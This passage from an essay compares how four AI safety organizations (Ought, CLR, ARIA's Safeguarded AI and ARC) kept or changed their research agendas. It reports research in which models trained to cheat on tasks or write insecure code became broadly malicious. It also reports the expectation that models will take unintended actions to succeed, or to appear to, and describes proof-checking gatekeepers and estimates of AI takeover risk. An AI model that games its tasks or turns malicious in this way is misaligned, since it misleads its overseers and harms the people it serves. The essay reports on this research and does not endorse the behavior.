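Ought first tested this in experiments with people. The Alignment Forum's *Ought* page lists updates on those experiments and a critic's "rant" against the whole approach. Language models then let Ought try the approach with software doing the small steps. In 2021 Ought started Elicit, a research assistant that searches and summarizes scientific papers. Ought's *AMA*, a question-and-answer session with readers, describes Elicit as an implementation of factored cognition that would be useful immediately and better for alignment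 in the long run.

In September 2023 Ought (2023) announced that it had turned its product, Elicit, into a separate company, sold it the intellectual property and transferred most of the staff. Three board members with no financial interest in the new company, including Christiano, made the decision. Elicit had raised $9 million. Ought kept a stake in the company and expected to do very little for the next few years, though it might resume work if Elicit made money.

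The board justified the move by citing Elicit's need for capital and the value of Ought's stake. In its statement, it did not say whether the premise had held up. Elicit's popularity does not settle that question either. Elicit had more than 1.5 million researchers as users by 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, but scientists will pay for a good, quick literature review whether or not the same technique could keep a superhuman AI honest.

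Ought's worry about judging AI by outcomes has held up better than its method of splitting problems into small steps. Christiano expects developers to train increasingly powerful models that take unintended actions to succeed at a task, or to appear to. His expectation is a reason to supervise each step, but it isn't evidence that hard problems can be split into steps small enough to supervise.

### New research leaders and an old purpose

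The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) works on s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on an enormous scale. It has concentrated on conflict between powerful AI systems because it believes that such conflict could be a major source of suffering and that research now can make it less likely.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), its executive director, Jesse Clifton, stepped down in January 2025. Tristan Cook took over as managing director and Mia Taylor as research director, but Taylor left in August. CLR also narrowed its research to two main subjects that year.

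The newer one is the "personas" that language models adopt. CLR worked on the original paper showing that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can become malicious in unrelated conversations. It later showed that training a model to cheat on its tasks can have the same effect. CLR also led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions openly ask for the bad behavior so that the model is less likely to pick it up as a general habit. Anthropic found that the remedy worked against cheating and the wider misbehavior that came from it.

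The other subject, "safe Pareto improvements", is closer to CLR's earlier work on conflict. These are arrangements that leave everyone in a dispute at least as well off as they would have been otherwise, however the dispute would have turned out. Suppose two companies are about to fight a lawsuit that will cost each of them $1 million. If both instead agree to accept the result of a mock trial that would reach the same verdict, the loser pays the same damages, but each company saves $1 million. CLR wants AI developers to adopt policies that would make advanced AI systems bargain in this way.

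It is hard to say how much of the refocusing was a response to evidence. The findings on personas were new and surprising, and gave CLR a reason to study how malice arises in training as well as how AI systems bargain. But the research leadership changed in the same year, and a new team would probably have chosen somewhat different projects anyway. CLR's purpose stayed the same, and it justifies the work on personas by arguing that malicious personas are especially worrying for anyone concerned about s-risks.

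CLR is also small enough that a few departures matter. It sought $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget, and it cut back its community work after staff left. It planned to hire one researcher to "ensure continuity" in its work on when to intervene. A research program that small could end because someone changes jobs, without anyone deciding whether it was worth continuing.

### A government program that changed its purpose

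The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 under David Dalrymple, known as davidad. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives its budget as £59 million. The programme aimed to let an AI control something important, such as a power grid, only when it could prove mathematically that its plan was safe. Engineers would write a model of the grid and a list of conditions it must never violate. The AI would propose an action with a proof, and a small, trusted program called the "gatekeeper" would check the proof before the action was carried out.

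Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that the program's founders hoped a successful demonstration would not only improve power grids but also build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers of this kind. That required time and depended on the most dangerous systems not becoming openly available first.

ARIA also thought it would have to pay for machine-learning research, because existing AI could not yet do the mathematics. It opened the first phase of a call for this work on April 2, 2025 (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*, 2025). Up to five teams had three and a half months to develop full proposals for a single £18 million grant, about 30 percent of the program's budget. The deadline for the second phase was October 1 (ARIA, 2025).

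Nobody received the grant. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 28, 2025), Dalrymple said every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now expected that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would arrive soon anyway. When he told two colleagues that he would probably reject every applicant, one asked why they didn't just stop. He agreed quickly, and ARIA's chief executive also agreed.

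That was slower than it sounds. By Dalrymple's own account, the first surprises came in late 2024, so the evidence had begun to arrive several months before ARIA opened the call. Some of the harm from the delay fell on the teams that wrote proposals.

ARIA next canceled a planned call for applications in physical systems. According to the program's page, AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. Organizations rarely admit so bluntly that a founding assumption was wrong. Dalrymple then became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had worked on the program since before it began, replaced him as director.

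In a new thesis in May 2026, Ammann moved the £18 million into software tools for mathematical proof and gave up on timely international agreement about gatekeepers. The program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with computer security, by helping AI agents write software that comes with a proof of correctness. The program is due to end in late 2027.

The method therefore survived while the reason for it changed, the opposite of what happened at MIRI and CLR. ARIA says its conviction in the vision is unchanged, but making firewalls secure is quite different from controlling how the world deploys powerful AI. Faster AI progress explains the change well. ARIA's next chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, may also have influenced it, since she had earlier led an American military research program on mathematically verified software.

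### Four paths compared

| | Central premise | Later evidence | What the organization did | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Networks have explanations, and finding them is affordable | Poor early results on real models, then success on random networks | Kept the premise and chose narrower targets | 2025, within about a year of the poor results |
| Ought | Hard thinking divides into small steps that people can check | Elicit found many users, which is a weak test | Moved the idea and most staff into a company | 2023, about two years after starting Elicit |
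| CLR | Work done now can prevent AI systems from causing vast suffering | Narrow training can make a model broadly malicious | Kept the purpose and refocused the research | 2025, the year its leaders changed |
| Safeguarded AI | There is time to make proof a condition for deploying powerful AI | AI advanced faster than expected and agreement became less likely | Kept the mathematics, canceled two calls and changed the purpose | About a year for the first cancellation, two for the new thesis |

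Four organizations chosen for their differences can't show how often founding agendas persist. Even in a random sample of four, if two had kept their agendas, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 7 to 93 percent. The cases also aren't independent, since Christiano founded one of the organizations and sat on the board that wound down another. They are also hard to classify. CLR still works to reduce s-risks but has changed its projects, so whether it kept its agenda depends on which of these counts as the agenda.

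Organizations that closed are easy to miss, which creates the same survivorship bias found in studies of firms. A list of alignment groups active in 2026 might well leave out Ought, and a group that failed after a year without publishing anything may have left no trace. Arb Research, which surveys the field, acknowledges that it tries to include early and obscure work but mostly captures work that is already visible.

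### The case that persistence is lock-in

An organization can keep an agenda because its people have nowhere else to use their skills. Matolcsi has described this from his 15 months at ARC, where he doubted the agenda from the start. At first he told himself that either his colleagues would convince him or he would show them that it could not work. After six months, he and his colleagues were repeating the same arguments. After eight, two visiting friends noticed that he changed the subject whenever they asked about his research, but he stayed for another seven months.

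He was a mathematician who considered himself very bad at coding, and the few other places in AI safety that wanted mathematicians looked even less promising. He feared he would find nothing else, but when he finally applied elsewhere, he received offers from the European AI Office and the British government's AI institute.

This is one person's experience, and Matolcsi says he is not accusing the colleagues who stayed. One of them replied that his objections concerned fine details several layers into the argument. Matolcsi answered that friends with no background raised the same objections within minutes. ARC was open about the disagreement, and its *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends his critique to readers.

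When a skeptic leaves, the average confidence of those who remain goes up without any new evidence. Benjamin Schneider described this process in ordinary workplaces, and it may be stronger where the work requires rare training. Donors can reinforce this effect. Those who give to CLR because they care about s-risks might stop if it took up another cause, so its purpose is probably harder to change than its projects.

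Safeguarded AI, which did change its plans, fits the same explanation. ARIA canceled a grant it had not yet awarded and a call it had not yet opened. It left the contracts of the researchers already building its mathematical tools unchanged, and in the rewritten thesis it gave those tools more money and a wider role. The tools may deserve the extra support, but they were also the part of the program that already had researchers working on it.

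### The case that persistence is right

A field can benefit when some groups hold on to unpopular ideas, and Christiano makes this argument for ARC. He thinks most alignment research tries to shape how models generalize from training, prevent harmful actions, or detect misalignment. He estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He expects that many of them would then fail together, so ARC is meant as a backup.

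The argument is stronger when the groups' failures are more closely linked. Suppose the popular approach has a 75 percent chance of working, and either works for every group or for none. Adding a second group to it leaves the chance of success at 75 percent. If the second group instead pursues an unrelated idea with a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one group succeeds rises to 77.5 percent (1 − 0.25 × 0.9). But if two groups using the popular approach would succeed or fail independently, adding the second would raise the chance to about 94 percent, and assigning it to the unrelated idea would be a mistake.

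Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20 to 19.6 percent. He also concedes that existing methods may well be good enough in principle and still fail because developers apply them badly, in which case another careful engineer at an AI company could do more good than another theorist at ARC. He made his case for ARC's work in a post that invited people to apply for jobs.

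Stopping early can also waste work that is nearly finished. A five-year project with a 50 percent chance of success takes ten years of work per expected success. If the evidence worsens after four years and the chance falls to 20 percent, finishing takes one more year, or five years of work per expected success. The project is then a better use of the next year than it was of the first, but only because the four years already spent have left less to do.

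ARC may be an example. If it had closed in early 2025, when its method had performed worse than the baseline and Matolcsi had just left, it would not have produced the 2026 result on random networks. Nobody knows yet how close that result brings ARC to its goal.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Lock-in and justified persistence look the same while an agenda is going badly, because in both cases the organization carries on and gives reasons. The difference becomes visible if the organization has written down beforehand what it assumes, what result would count against the assumption, when it will check, and what it will do if the result is bad. If that result occurs, an organization that was persisting for good reasons should change course, while one that is locked in will tend to find a new reason to continue.

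The test can pass a weak agenda if leaders choose a condition they are sure to satisfy, so it helps if a doubter agrees to the condition in advance. It can also fail a good agenda that misses a deadline through bad luck. An end date, like those in some foundations' charters, is cruder because it forces a decision whatever the evidence. Safeguarded AI has such a date. Ammann's thesis also lists assumptions to keep under review, including that leading AI models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030, but sets no threshold at which the program would stop.

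ARC meets part of the test. Christiano has named the two premises and put rough odds on them. He has also said that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months of his return, which means between February and August 2027. Suppose half of all failures would be visible by August 2027. If none has appeared by then, the chance of success should rise from 10 percent to about 18 percent (0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5)).

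He has not said publicly which result would count as failure, or how ARC would respond. The staff overview comes closer, treating good examples of explained structure in simple computations as a big win and continued failure to find any as "a huge red flag", but it sets no deadline.

Because ARC has no written condition, its past is already hard to judge. Its move in 2025 from real language models to random networks may have been a sensible decision to solve an easier problem first, or a retreat to a goal it could reach. Outsiders could tell which if ARC had said in 2024 what it expected its method to achieve on real models.

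ARC could still do this for the next stage, perhaps by committing to beat sampling by August 2027 on a trained network of an agreed size and depth, using an explanation that its own software found during training. It could ask Matolcsi whether success would change his mind, and say now which projects it would end if the attempt failed.
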